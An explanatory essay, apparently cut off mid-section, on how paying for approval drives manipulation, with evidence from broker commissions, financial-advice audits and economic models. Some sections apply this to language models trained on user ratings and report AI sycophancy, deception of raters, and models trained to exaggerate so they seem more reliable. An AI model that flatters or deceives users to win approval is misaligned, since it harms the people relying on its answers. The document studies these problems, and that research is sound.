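# How approval-based rewards turn into manipulation: evidence from sales, financial advice and AI trained on user feedback

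## What it means to be paid for a client's approval

An approval-based reward depends on whether the person being advised approves (through a purchase, a signature or a rating), not on whether that person ends up better off. Salespeople and many financial advisers earn their living from such rewards. Since the late 2010s, companies have also used people's judgements of answers to train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Economists, financial regulators and AI researchers have all encountered the problem that whatever wins approval earns the reward. That can include manipulation, meaning influence that exploits a person's mistakes, ignorance or weaknesses instead of giving good reasons.

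For example, on June 30, 2008, JPMorgan Chase issued two one-year bonds at the same price, one paying 11.25% interest and the other 9.00%. Both would repay the investor in full unless Microsoft's share price closed below $22.68 during the year, in which case the investor would instead receive 35.27 Microsoft shares for every $1,000 invested. In *Brokers vs. Retail Investors*, Egan (2014) calls the 9% bond a dominated product, meaning that another available product is better whatever the client's preferences. Yet investors bought more than ten times as much of the 9% bond as of the 11.25% bond. JPMorgan paid brokers a commission on each sale, 3.09% of its value for the worse bond and 2.15% for the better one.

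On a $10,000 investment, the broker therefore earned $309 instead of $215, and the client gave up $225 in interest, which the bank saved. The bank spent $94 of that on the higher commission and kept $131. One pair of bonds cannot prove that the commission caused the sales, since the buyers may never have heard of the 11.25% bond. But the broker largely decided which bonds they heard about, and Egan counted more than 100 bonds from such pairs in American data for 2008 to 2012. The law did not prevent such sales either. When the study appeared in a journal in 2019, Egan noted that American brokers owed their clients no fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act in a client's best interest.

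The buyer of the 9% bond consented by signing, and probably felt some satisfaction that day, because ordinary bonds paid far less. But the buyer ended up $225 worse off than necessary. An employer or a bank could pay an adviser for a client's consent, satisfaction or benefit. JPMorgan paid for consent. If the brokers' employers had given bonuses for happy customers, they would have paid for satisfaction, and the brokers might well have sold the same bond. Paying for consent and paying for satisfaction are both approval-based rewards. To pay for benefit, someone would have to compare the bond the client bought with an alternative the client never saw.

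### Why clients struggle to judge advice

With most purchases, the buyer soon learns whether the product is good. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, distinguish ordinary goods such as petrol, whose characteristics everyone knows, from clothes, which a buyer has to inspect first, and from wine, which a buyer can judge only by drinking it. Advice, like medical treatment and car repair, is what economists call a credence good. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, define these as goods where the expert knows more than the consumer about the quality the consumer needs. Often the consumer still doesn't know after using the good. The faults in a retirement plan drawn up at 55 may not appear until the client is 80, and even then the client cannot easily tell whether the advice or the stock market was to blame.

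In a study published in 2012, ASIC, the Australian financial regulator, compared clients' satisfaction with the quality of the advice they had received. It collected 64 pieces of retirement advice that real clients had received from advisers they had found themselves. Its analysts graded each one against benchmarks they had developed with a panel that included industry representatives. They graded two pieces (3%) good, 58% adequate and 39% poor. Yet 86% of the clients called their advice good and 81% trusted it "a lot", according to *Disclosure* (2019), a joint report by ASIC and the Dutch markets regulator, AFM.

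Comparing 86% with 3% is a little unfair to the clients, who may have used "good" for what the analysts called adequate. The poor ratings are a better comparison. The analysts rated 39% of the advice poor, while only 5% of clients did, according to the investment site InvestSMART. The sample was small, and the analysts graded the advice on paper, years before anyone could know how the retirements would turn out.

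ASIC and AFM recount a Dutch comparison that supports the same conclusion. Clients' online ratings of mortgage advisers were unrelated to the ratings from a bank that worked with those advisers. The bank's opinion isn't a pure measure of client benefit either, but if both ratings had tracked quality, they should have agreed at least somewhat.

According to *Consumers can't tell good advice from bad* (2012), an article in the trade paper Professional Planner, clients instead go by whether the adviser seems trustworthy and asks what seem to be the right questions. One investor in an earlier Australian study bought a risky unlisted debenture, a kind of company loan, from a salesperson who had won her trust with "a good hard yak in Polish". The article concludes that an advisory firm that checks its quality by surveying its own clients may get a misleading picture. If the firm also bases its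 advisers' pay on the survey, it rewards them for the impression they make on clients, whether or not their advice is good.

### What different kinds of pay reward

The table sets out the common arrangements in their pure forms.

| Pay structure | What earns the money | When it arrives | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | Time in the job | Every month, whatever clients decide | None of the three directly |
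| Commission | A sale, often in proportion to its value | At the sale or soon after | Consent |
| Trail fee | The client's continuing to hold the product | For as long as the client holds it | Continued consent, which may be mere inertia |
| Sales quota | Reaching the number of sales needed for a bonus or to keep the job | At the end of each day, month or quarter | Consent, above all to the sale that reaches the number |
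| Satisfaction score | A client's rating or survey answer | Shortly after the meeting or sale | Satisfaction |
| Flat fee | The advice itself, at a fixed price | When the adviser delivers it, whether or not the client then buys | Consent to hire the adviser, not to buy a product |

Real pay plans mix these kinds of payment. Even on a salary, a bank clerk who will lose the job after missing a quota is in effect paid for customers' consent. Canadian mutual fund advisers typically receive an up-front commission and then a trail fee, and share both with their firms, so the firms also have an interest in the sale. Some advisers charge a percentage of the client's assets, which comes closer to paying for benefit because the fee grows when the investments do, but it also grows when the client moves savings over from elsewhere. ASIC listed both these fees and commissions among the arrangements that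 had affected the advice it reviewed.

### Persuasion, manipulation and honest error

An adviser who gets a client's approval has not necessarily done anything wrong, since clients often need persuading to save more or to insure a house. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) offers a usable test, which is that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the other person's scrutiny. The case for the 9% bond fails this test because it would not hold up once the client knew about the 11.25% bond.

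Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes accounts that treat manipulation as a way around reason, as trickery or as pressure short of coercion. Each has trouble with some familiar cases. The trickery account, for instance, doesn't easily cover nagging. Robert Noggle's "Mistake Account" tries to unite trickery and pressure by treating both as ways of leading someone into a mistake. Trickery leads the victim into a faulty belief or emotion, while pressure leads the victim to give in against their better judgement. The definition used here is close to Noggle's.

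It also leaves out intent, which is open to dispute. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* requires a deliberate subversion of honesty or autonomy, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) lists intent, incentives, covertness and harm as its four marks of manipulation. Michael Klenk, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, requires less: a manipulator disregards whether the method of influence reveals any reasons to the person influenced. A broker who repeats a pitch because it sells, without asking why it sells, fits that description. A language model might fit it too, even though nobody can yet say much with confidence about a model's intentions.

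Mis-selling means selling a product that does not suit the customer's needs, whether the adviser manipulates the customer or sincerely believes in a bad product. Sincere belief is common. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, compared the private investments of Canadian advisers with those of their clients. The advisers traded often, chased recent winners and bought expensive funds with their own money, as their clients did on their advice, and they carried on after leaving the industry. A 2016 draft of the paper, covering 4,733 advisers with their own portfolios, found that both groups had risk-adjusted returns of −3% to −2% a year after fees. The advisers earned commissions on their own purchases, which slightly weakens the comparison, but commissions cannot explain their choices after they left.

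Bad results alone do not show manipulation. Other evidence includes the adviser's own portfolio, whether the advice changes when only the commission changes, and whether the mistakes tend to favor the adviser's income, since honest errors have no particular reason to do so. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, looked for this pattern with a mystery-shopper audit, in which trained people pose as clients and record the advice they get. Some shoppers brought portfolios with a bias that suited advisers' interests, and others brought portfolios that ran against those interests. The advisers often reinforced the biases that suited their interests. Economists use the term catering for shaping advice to what the client already believes or wants to hear. The advisers also pushed expensive funds on shoppers who already held cheap, well-diversified ones, though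 an adviser who sincerely believed in expensive funds would have done the same.

Even when advisers sincerely believe in what they recommend, the way they are paid can be partly to blame for bad advice. Linnainmaa and colleagues note that people who believe in actively managed funds are more likely to become advisers. If commissions then keep the persuasive believers in business while sceptics earn too little to stay, the pay will have shaped the advice without making any adviser dishonest. Something similar can happen to a language model in training.

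### How ratings train a language model

Developers first train a language model on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. They then train it on examples of good answers. After that, they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train it towards answers that people are predicted to prefer.

1. The model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A rater, usually a paid one, reads both and picks the better.
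3. From many thousands of such choices the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict human ratings. It gives any answer a numerical score.
4. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model's internal numbers so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This step repeats many times.

The third step usually uses a formula from the statisticians Bradley and Terry's 1952 work on paired comparisons. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' actual choices as closely as possible, but the formula includes no measure of what happened to anyone who acted on the answer.

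Reinforcement learning from user feedback replaces the paid raters with the people who use the model. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain that a company might want this because the ratings are free, track what customers like, and allow the model to adapt to each person. A user normally sees one answer and clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, so the training method has to work from ratings of single answers instead of comparisons between two. The company collects conversations with the current version, updates the model towards the liked answers and away from the disliked ones, releases the new version and collects again. Williams and colleagues ran this loop with simulated users.

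A user's thumbs-up can mislead for much the same reasons as a client's satisfaction. People enjoy hearing that they are right, and they rate an answer at once, while the harm may come later. They also cannot see everything the model did, so a user may give a good rating to a message confirming a flight booking that actually failed. Williams and colleagues call a user gameable if harmful or deceptive answers can lead that user to give a positive rating. The mildest form of the problem is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or good advice, which is the same behavior as catering. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025 because it was sycophantic.

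In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured satisfaction and benefit separately. They had 200 people shop with the help of one of two chatbots. Both had been trained on ratings from simulated customers, who rated the first chatbot straight after the conversation and the second after learning how the purchase had turned out. The human shoppers' immediate ratings were about equal, at 3.74 out of 5 for the first chatbot and 3.69 for the second, but the second chatbot's customers benefited more. The researchers scored benefit as −1 for buying something that lacked the required feature, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for getting the feature at the lowest price. The first chatbot's customers averaged −0.16 and the second's 0.43. Regret, measured by whether buyers chose to return the item, was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second.

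### A commission is not a rating

When a reward depends on another person's approval, what determines whether that person approves for good reasons or because they are mistaken, and which changes to the reward make a difference? Both fields face this question. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* partly answers it for AI systems: the incentive to manipulate depends on how easily a system can influence people, so a system that can't influence them has little to gain from trying. The same seems true of brokers, and economists have built formal models of mis-selling around similar considerations.

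But findings about brokers do not automatically apply to chatbots. A broker can earn a larger commission on one bond than on another, which is a reason to favour it, whereas a thumbs-up is worth the same whatever the model recommended. A broker also keeps the commission when the client is unhappy, at least until the client cancels or complains, while a good rating requires the user to be pleased at the moment of rating. Ratings may therefore discourage bullying and encourage flattery. A broker also knows the pay scale and can decide to ignore it and earn less, but training on ratings changes which answers a model tends to give, even if the model has no information that it is being rated. The closest counterpart to the thumbs-up in finance is the satisfaction score, but most of the research on advisers concerns pay for sales.

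## What economic theory predicts about paid advice

An employer can count an adviser's sales but usually cannot see whether each sale suited the client. Most economic theory about paid advice starts from this problem. In the standard treatment, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom asked why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they can measure output well and their staff would respond to a bonus.

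Suppose a school pays teachers according to their students' test scores, and the tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. A teacher who spends an hour on curiosity gives up pay she could have earned by teaching basic skills, even if the tests measure those skills perfectly. Some teachers also cheat. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a 1989 case in Greenville, South Carolina, in which a teacher gave her students answers to the statewide tests to improve her own rating.

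Their formal version concerns a builder remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. The builder finds an hour of careful work exactly as tiring as an hour of fast work, and will put in a certain number of hours without any bonus. The owner pays a fixed sum β plus an amount α for each unit of measured speed. If α is zero, the builder doesn't mind how the hours are split and can do as the owner asks. If α is even slightly above zero, an hour of care earns less than an hour of speed, so the builder stops taking care altogether. If a careless job is worthless to the owner, the owner does best to set α at zero.

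Real builders are less extreme, and the result weakens if care and speed make each other easier. Still, the harder a task is to measure, the less strongly pay should reward other tasks that compete with it for the same hours. This applies to advisers because a sale is easy to measure, but it is hard to measure whether the sale suits the client.

Holmstrom and Milgrom found some support in research on firms that sell electronic components. The best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales force, instead of using independent representatives, was how hard it was to measure each person's sales. On their theory, a firm that has trouble measuring sales should want weak sales incentives, which are easier to maintain among employees. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the firm's choice of sales force, not how salespeople treated customers. Their analysis also suggests that, instead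 of weakening incentives, a firm could give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another.

### One agent with two jobs

*Misselling through Agents* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2009) applies this reasoning to salespeople who both find customers and advise them.

1. The firm sets the product's price and the agent's pay.
2. The agent decides whether to make the effort of looking for a customer, and if so finds one with some probability.
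3. The agent privately learns how likely the product is to suit that customer.
4. The agent recommends buying or not buying, and the customer decides.
5. If the product was unsuitable, the firm may find out, perhaps from a complaint. It also faces fines, legal costs or a damaged reputation.

The firm can't tell an agent who never looked for a customer from one who found a customer and honestly sent them away, because neither brings in a sale. To get the agent to look at all, the firm has to pay more for a sale than for no sale. That higher pay also gives an agent who finds a customer a reason to recommend the product whether or not it suits the customer.

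A simplified example shows how the size of the commission affects which customers an agent gains from selling to. Suppose an unsuitable sale costs the agent 300 in lost pay or future business, and let q be the chance that the product suits the customer. The agent earns the commission on a sale but has an expected loss of 300 × (1 − q), so selling is worthwhile for the agent when q exceeds 1 − (commission ÷ 300). The table applies this rule to 90 customers whose values of q are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

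| Commission | The agent sells when q exceeds | Sales | Unsuitable sales, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2/3 | 30 | 5 |
| 200 | 1/3 | 60 | 20 |
| 300 | 0 | 90 | 45 |

Doubling the commission from 100 to 200 doubles the sales and quadruples the unsuitable ones, because the product is less likely to suit the extra customers. Any agent who weighs the commission against the 300 will behave this way, even one who means no harm.

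In the full model, an agent caught making an unsuitable sale forfeits both commission and salary instead of paying a fixed penalty. Inderst and Ottaviani give a simplified version in an appendix, and adding illustrative numbers to it shows why honest advice is expensive. Suppose that looking for a customer takes effort equivalent to 20 in pay and succeeds 40% of the time, that the product suits half of all customers, and that the firm detects a quarter of unsuitable sales. A search then leads to a suitable sale 20% of the time, so the commission must be at least 100 to make the effort worthwhile. The firm must also pay a salary of at least 300, because with a lower salary the agent would gain by selling to unsuitable customers. At 300, an agent who turns away an unsuitable customer keeps the salary, while one who sells has a 75% chance of keeping 400, which is worth the same on average.

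If customers become harder to find, so that a search succeeds only 20% of the time, the commission has to rise to 200 and the salary to 600. A firm that raised only the commission would make it profitable to sell to everyone.

Keeping the agent honest in the original case costs the firm an average of 320 per search, compared with 20 if it lets the agent sell to anybody. The extra 300 prevents one unsuitable sale in every five searches, so at a given price the firm gains from honest advice only if each unsuitable sale would cost it more than 1,500. If the firm could detect half of the unsuitable sales instead of a quarter, the necessary salary would fall to 100 and the threshold to 500.

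Several of the paper's results follow from this arithmetic. Better detection raises the standard of advice. So does having one employee find customers and another advise them, because the adviser's pay no longer has to reward finding customers. The effect of competition is less certain. New rivals can make customers scarcer, which lowers the standard because firms need steeper commissions. But rivals may also force prices down, which makes mis-selling less tempting. An industry that regulates itself will set penalties too low, because firms count the agent's salary as a cost, while for society it only moves money from the firm to the agent.

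A given penalty improves advice less when customers receive it as compensation than when it goes elsewhere. This is because customers who expect compensation will pay more for the product, and the higher price makes each sale more attractive to the firm. A bigger penalty still improves advice in either case.

Customers in this model can't see the agent's pay, but on average they guess correctly how much mis-selling it produces and pay less for the product accordingly. The firm would earn more if it could prove that it pays for honesty, so disclosing the pay plan raises both its profit and the standard of advice. Inderst and Ottaviani doubt that a firm could do this convincingly by itself, since few customers can check a pay plan and the firm could always add a less visible incentive.

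### When providers compete for the adviser

Independent advisers choose between the products of different companies, and each company can pay for a recommendation. Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, which reached a journal in 2012, examine an adviser who must recommend product A or product B. Let q now be the chance that A is the better fit, f(A) and f(B) the two commissions, and w the value the adviser places on getting the match right, whether from conscience or from fear of a fine. The adviser recommends A when q exceeds

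1/2 − (f(A) − f(B)) / 2w.

With w at 300 and equal commissions, the cutoff is 1/2, which is unbiased, even if both companies pay 1,000. If A pays 100 more than B, the cutoff falls to 1/3. If A pays 300 more, the adviser always recommends A. So high commissions bias the choice between products only if they differ. For the two JPMorgan bonds, the formula implies that a broker who knew about both would sell the worse one for an extra $94 only if the broker valued doing right by the client at less than $94.

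A difference in commissions can also be useful. Suppose product A costs 200 less to provide than product B, and the right product is worth 600 more to a customer than the wrong one. If A has a 40% chance of being the better fit, recommending it loses 120 in expected fit but saves 200 in cost, a net gain of 80. An adviser who considered only fit would recommend B. But A's provider has a wider margin and can pay a larger commission, which pushes the adviser towards A.

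In the model, each provider charges the full amount its product is worth to a customer who has heard the advice, so the 200 goes to the providers and the adviser rather than the customer. The argument that commissions help customers therefore holds only if something else, such as price competition, passes part of the saving on to them.

In this model, disclosure affects commissions by changing what customers will pay. A company that secretly raises its commission wins more recommendations and can keep its price the same. If customers can see the commission, they trust the recommendation less and will pay less for the product, so both companies lower their commissions. The company with lower costs cuts its commission more, and some of its customers move to the other company. If advisers already care a lot about suitability, the lower-cost company had too few customers even before disclosure,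 so disclosure makes the market less efficient. Disclosure helps when advisers care little about suitability, because hidden commissions had sent that company too many customers. If the two companies are equally efficient, disclosure lowers commissions but doesn't change the advice.

A cap can backfire in a similar way. If it is low enough to bind both companies, they pay the same commission, and the adviser recommends whichever product seems to fit better, even if it costs much more to provide. Disclosure and caps may also discourage advisers from gaining expertise. Customers will pay extra for well-informed advice, and when commissions are hidden, competition between companies passes much of that money to the adviser. Disclosure leaves more of it with the companies, so the adviser has less reason to pay for training.

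These results depend on customers being able to compare two commissions and work out how far to discount the advice, which is difficult. They also depend on the disclosure being complete. Inderst and Ottaviani list ways a provider can reward an adviser outside the commission, including research payments and training courses at expensive resorts. Researchers later had a chance to look for a shift away from disclosed commissions in India, where a disclosure rule covered only some insurance products.

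### Trusting and wary customers

In a survey of 6,000 recent buyers of financial products in Europe, more than half thought that advisers, or even the provider's own staff, gave completely independent advice. Inderst and Ottaviani (2011) cite this survey in *How (not) to pay for advice* and examine what happens when some customers are more suspicious than others. Their "wary" customers understand that a provider may pay for recommendations, while their "naive" customers assume the advice is unbiased whatever the adviser earns.

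A wary customer who sees an expensive product infers that the provider has a reason to pay a commission on it, and trusts the recommendation less. The provider therefore does best to sell the product at cost and pay no commission. The adviser then openly charges the customer a fee for advice, much of which goes back to the provider, and the advice is unbiased because nobody profits from the customer's choice.

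The same companies do the reverse with trusting customers. Suppose such a customer thinks the adviser has a 30% chance of recommending the expensive product, but the commission has made the real chance 50%. Raising the product's price by 100 brings in 50 on average. The customer expects the increase to cost only 30, so will accept it if the adviser's fee falls by 30. The provider and adviser are 20 better off together, and they can repeat the exchange until the fee reaches zero. Advice then seems free, but the customer pays for it through the high price of a product the adviser recommends too often.

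The same survey found that only about 5% of those who bought through an adviser or broker had paid a fee directly. This is consistent with customers trusting their advisers, although people may dislike up-front fees for many other reasons.

In this model, a ban on commissions protects trusting customers but can leave wary ones with worse advice. Some specialized products suit only a few people, and an adviser on a flat fee has little reason to do the work of finding out whether a particular client is one of them. A commission gives the adviser a reason, and although it also introduces some bias, the advice may be better overall. Inderst and Ottaviani prefer disclosure, provided it makes trusting customers wary. It may not, since they cite experiments in which many people followed advice more than they should have even after learning what the adviser stood to gain. Companies are unlikely to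 make customers wary themselves, because even a monopolist earns more from customers who trust too much.

The distinction also applies to flattery by AI systems. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) contains a small model in which two users with opposite leanings consult an AI that tilts its answer towards each user's leaning. In the model, users who expect the right amount of tilt subtract it, and on average their views end up closer together, as they would with an honest adviser. Users who underestimate the tilt converge less.

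### Rewarding agreement

None of these models quite describes a rating, because a person who rates an answer often judges it against their own opinion. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) analyses this situation in a firm that has no objective measure of a worker's performance and relies on a supervisor's judgement. Workers then have an incentive to conform to the supervisor's opinion.

A supervisor can have good reason to reward agreement, because it is a sign of effort. Suppose a site is equally likely to be good or bad for a new shop. The supervisor's hunch about it is right 70% of the time. A worker who does the research is right 80% of the time, and one who doesn't can only guess. The researcher agrees with the supervisor 62% of the time and the guesser 50%, so paying for agreement encourages research. But if the worker learns the supervisor's hunch beforehand, repeating it guarantees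 agreement, and the worker has no reason to do the research. The firm then gets an answer that is right 70% of the time instead of 80%.

Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay and accept less effort in return for honesty, which is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend for the builder. This trade-off may be avoidable. *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) shows that an optimally designed contract can get the worker both to make the effort and to report truthfully, but bonuses for agreement and thumbs-up buttons are not contracts of this kind.

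People often reveal their hunch when they ask a chatbot a question. An adviser may lean towards that hunch even without a bonus for agreeing, because the client can always reject every option. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who shares the decision-maker's preferences, except that the adviser gives no weight to the value of rejecting every option. When that value is moderate, the adviser recommends options that look better to the decision-maker, even in cases where both would be better off with a different one.

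There is also a reason to expect the opposite. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, study a company that wants its language model to seem, on every topic, as reliable as advertised. Suppose a user believes that a diet takes off 2 kg, and the model's evidence points to 6 kg. A reliable model can put 80% of the weight on its evidence and answer 5.2 kg. A less reliable one should put only 50% on it and answer 4 kg. An answer further from the user's belief therefore suggests a more reliable model, so a company that wants the weaker model to pass for the stronger one gains by training it to exaggerate. This holds whether users check every answer or a fixed share of them.

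The direction can change when users check surprising answers more often than expected ones. A check tends to hurt the weaker model, because its answers are usually further from the truth, so the company gains by giving answers that users are less likely to check. If the difference in checking is large enough, the company's best policy is to shift at least some answers towards what the user already believes, even though it isn't rewarded for agreement itself. The economic model assumes that users know how the company trained its system, which few do. But it makes flattery depend on which answers users check, and that can be observed.

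### Five predictions

1. Advice follows pay where clients cannot judge it. This comes directly from the mis-selling and kickback models. In a choice between products, the difference in commission should matter and the general level should not, and the effect should be smaller for advisers who have more to lose from a bad recommendation.

2. Advisers cater to clients' mistaken beliefs. Prendergast and Che and colleagues derive something close to this, but for bosses and decision-makers who may well be right. Extending it to clients' mistakes is an informal step, though a short one, since a false belief is as easy to agree with as a true one. If Cheng and Reshidi are right, catering should be strongest where people check only the advice that surprises them.

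3. The least discerning clients get the worst advice. *How (not) to pay for advice* supports this as a comparison between markets: where enough customers are trusting, companies may earn more by designing an offer for them alone. The idea that one adviser sizes up each client and treats the trusting ones worse is informal. It seems plausible wherever advisers meet clients in person.

4. Abuse moves to whatever nobody measures or discloses. For measurement, this follows from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which a reward for one task draws effort away from the others. For disclosure it is informal, and rests on the observation that companies have many other ways to reward an adviser.

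5. Thresholds such as sales quotas concentrate abuse. This is informal too. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that pay rises in a straight line with output, and none of the other models includes a quota. The reasoning can borrow the agent who loses 300 by an unsuitable sale. Replace the commission of 100 with a bonus of 1,000 for reaching ten sales, so that the average reward per sale is the same at the target. An agent who has made nine sales and has one customer left now gains 1,000 by selling to that customer, however unsuitable the product. An agent who has made four gains nothing. Abuse should therefore cluster just before the deadline, among the people who are just short of the target.

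## What undercover clients found when they asked for financial advice

Sales records show what clients bought but usually not what they asked for, so a bad purchase may have been the client's own idea. In a mystery-shopper audit, researchers script what each client needs, already owns and mistakenly believes, and they send clients with different stories to advisers at random. If the advice differs by more than chance would explain, the stories must be the reason.

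Economists have used this method in Boston, India and Hong Kong. Their results help test the predictions that advisers recommend what pays them more, that they cater to clients' mistaken beliefs, and that the least discerning clients get the worst advice.

### Boston: praise first, then a new portfolio

In 2008, Mullainathan and colleagues sent professional mystery shoppers to financial advisers in and around Boston to ask how they should invest their retirement savings. Each shopper brought one of four randomly assigned portfolios. The four included a returns-chasing portfolio, which held whatever had recently done well, and one that held stock in the client's own employer, so the client could lose both job and savings if the employer went bankrupt. Another was well diversified and held cheap index funds, which buy all the shares in a market index.

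The return-chasing client's mistake raises an adviser's income, because it leads to more trading and more purchases of actively managed funds, whose managers pick stocks and charge higher fees. The client with company stock is also making a mistake, but it earns the adviser nothing, so correcting it is both honest and profitable. The client with index funds is right, but the adviser earns more by talking the client out of them.

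The Boston advisers tended to encourage the clients who chased returns and to argue with those who held index funds. An adviser who only wanted to please would have agreed with all three kinds of client, while an honest one would have corrected all but the index fund holders. The advisers recommended actively managed funds in about half of all visits and index funds in only 7.5%. When they mentioned fees at all, they usually played them down, according to Schoar's (2015) statement for a congressional forum, *Middle Class Economics Forum*.

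The advisers often praised the client's portfolio early in the meeting, then advised the client to move out of it. Praise costs an adviser no money, and it may make a client more willing to listen to the advice that follows. But when agreeing with the client would have cost the adviser fees, the adviser stopped agreeing after the opening of the conversation.

The researchers planned 480 visits but stopped after 284, or about 70 per portfolio if the visits were evenly spread. The smaller sample makes comparisons between portfolios less precise than intended, but this hardly matters for a gap as wide as that between 50% and 7.5%.

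Schoar also reported that advisers with a fiduciary duty gave better and less biased advice than those registered only as brokers, and were less likely to move clients out of index funds or reinforce mistaken beliefs. The main text of the 2012 paper does not include this comparison. The researchers could not assign the duty at random, and advisers who accept it may differ from brokers in their pay, clients and opinions about investing, so the comparison cannot isolate the duty's effect.

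### India: what the client needs and what the client has heard

The Boston study doesn't show what advisers do when a client's mistake would cost the adviser money. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar included this case in an experiment reported in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (2012). They sent shoppers to life insurance agents in India, where about 90% of buyers went through an agent.

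The agents sold two main kinds of policy. Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies within a set period. Whole life and endowment policies combine insurance with savings and eventually pay out even if the customer lives. These policies cost far more than term insurance and usually paid agents higher commissions.

For most people, whole life insurance was a worse choice than term insurance combined with savings, whether they lived or died. A 35-year-old man who wanted 500,000 rupees of coverage (about $10,000 at the time) could buy an endowment policy from the state-owned Life Insurance Corporation for 25,186 rupees a year for 16 years. Or he could buy a 25-year term policy for 2,767 rupees a year and put the remaining 22,419 into government savings certificates, which paid 8% and had the same tax treatment. With the second option, his family would receive more no matter which year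 he died. If he lived, his savings after 25 years would be worth 50% more than the endowment policy's payout. One reason was that the insurer calculated its annual bonuses only on the original coverage, without compounding them.

In the first two dozen pilot visits, every agent proposed a whole life or endowment policy. The researchers then had the shoppers say outright that they wanted coverage against risk and preferred to save in a bank. Even so, agents recommended term insurance in only 9% of the 60 pilot visits. The shoppers themselves seem to have recognised that term insurance was the better choice. After the study, the researchers offered the three who had stayed to the end 5,000 rupees each towards a life insurance policy of their choice, and all three chose term.

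The one good argument for whole life insurance is that it penalizes customers who miss a payment, which may help people who cannot otherwise make themselves save. In the main experiment, a random half of the shoppers said they wanted to save but lacked the discipline, so whole life insurance was at least defensible. The other half said they wanted to protect their families at an affordable cost, so term insurance suited them. Separately, a random half of all the shoppers said they had heard that term insurance might be a good product for them, and the other half said the same of whole life insurance, which made four kinds of client.

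| The client needs | The client has heard good things about | Suitable advice | Advice that usually pays the agent more | Advice that agrees with the client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Term | Term | Whole life | Term |
| Term | Whole life | Term | Whole life | Whole life |
| Whole life | Term | Whole life | Whole life | Term |
| Whole life | Whole life | Whole life | Whole life | Whole life |

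The most informative case is the client who needs whole life insurance but has heard good things about term. An honest agent and one seeking the larger commission would both recommend whole life, so the only reason to bring up term is that the client expects it. If agents still move towards term, they are trying to get the client to say yes, not simply pushing the product with the larger commission.

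The advice was poor overall. Of the shoppers who needed term insurance, agents advised 5% to buy only term and 74% to buy only whole life. One agent asked a shopper who wanted term insurance, "Are you planning on killing yourself?" Another said that term insurance was not for women.

The insurance agents responded to what the undercover shoppers said. They were 12 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in their recommendation when the shopper expressed a need for it, and 10 points more likely when the shopper had merely heard that it was a good product. Anagol and colleagues found no sign that the shopper's belief mattered less when it contradicted the shopper's need. They conclude that agents went along with mistaken beliefs even when correcting them would have led to a higher commission.

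The Indian agents also catered to clients when the commission gave them no reason to. This is the most important result of the three audits for applying the evidence to ratings. If agents had only pushed the best-paid product, we could infer little from their behavior about a system trained on thumbs-ups, which are all worth the same.

The evidence is weaker than a result this important needs. The researchers infer it from finding no statistically significant difference between clients whose beliefs matched their needs and clients whose beliefs did not, but they could easily have missed a modest difference. The agents also gave up little by agreeing with clients. Most agents who mentioned term insurance offered it as an addition to a whole life policy, not as a replacement. When a client spoke well of term insurance, the chance that the agent recommended buying it alone rose by only about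 2 percentage points.

Even recommending term insurance instead of whole life might not have cost an agent much. Among clients who both needed term insurance and had heard good things about it, agents who recommended term proposed premiums of about 31,000 rupees a year, and agents who recommended whole life proposed about 28,000. The term policies provided more than four times as much coverage, at 2.3 million rupees compared with 522,000. One bank that sold policies for the insurer MetLife capped the first year's commission at 25% of the premium for term and 35% for whole life. At those rates, the agent would earn 7,750 rupees in the first year from the term policy and 9,800 from the whole life policy. Recommending term would therefore earn the agent more first-year commission on average if it raised the chance of a sale by more than about a quarter, for instance from 40% to 51%. Agents earn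 no commission without a sale, so an agent who cares only about income has good reason to agree with a client who seems to have made up their mind.

Neither the client's need nor the client's belief had a significant effect on the total premium agents recommended. The shoppers reported that agents typically began by working out how much the client could afford each month, not how much coverage the family would need. The agents seem to have first decided how much the client would spend and then chosen a product that matched the client's opinions.

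An agent who hears that a client is interested in term insurance may take this as a clue that the client needs it, so the agent's response could be an attempt to help rather than to cater to the client. Anagol and colleagues reply that, in that case, a vague report of having heard something should have influenced agents less than a direct statement of need, and less still when the two conflicted. The first part of this reply is persuasive because the two effects were nearly equal. The second part again depends on a difference that the study may have been too small to detect.

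### Does a rival agent improve the advice?

The shoppers also varied what they told agents about where they had heard of the product. Some named a friend, and others named another agent they were thinking of buying from. If competition disciplines agents, the shoppers who mentioned a rival should have received better advice.

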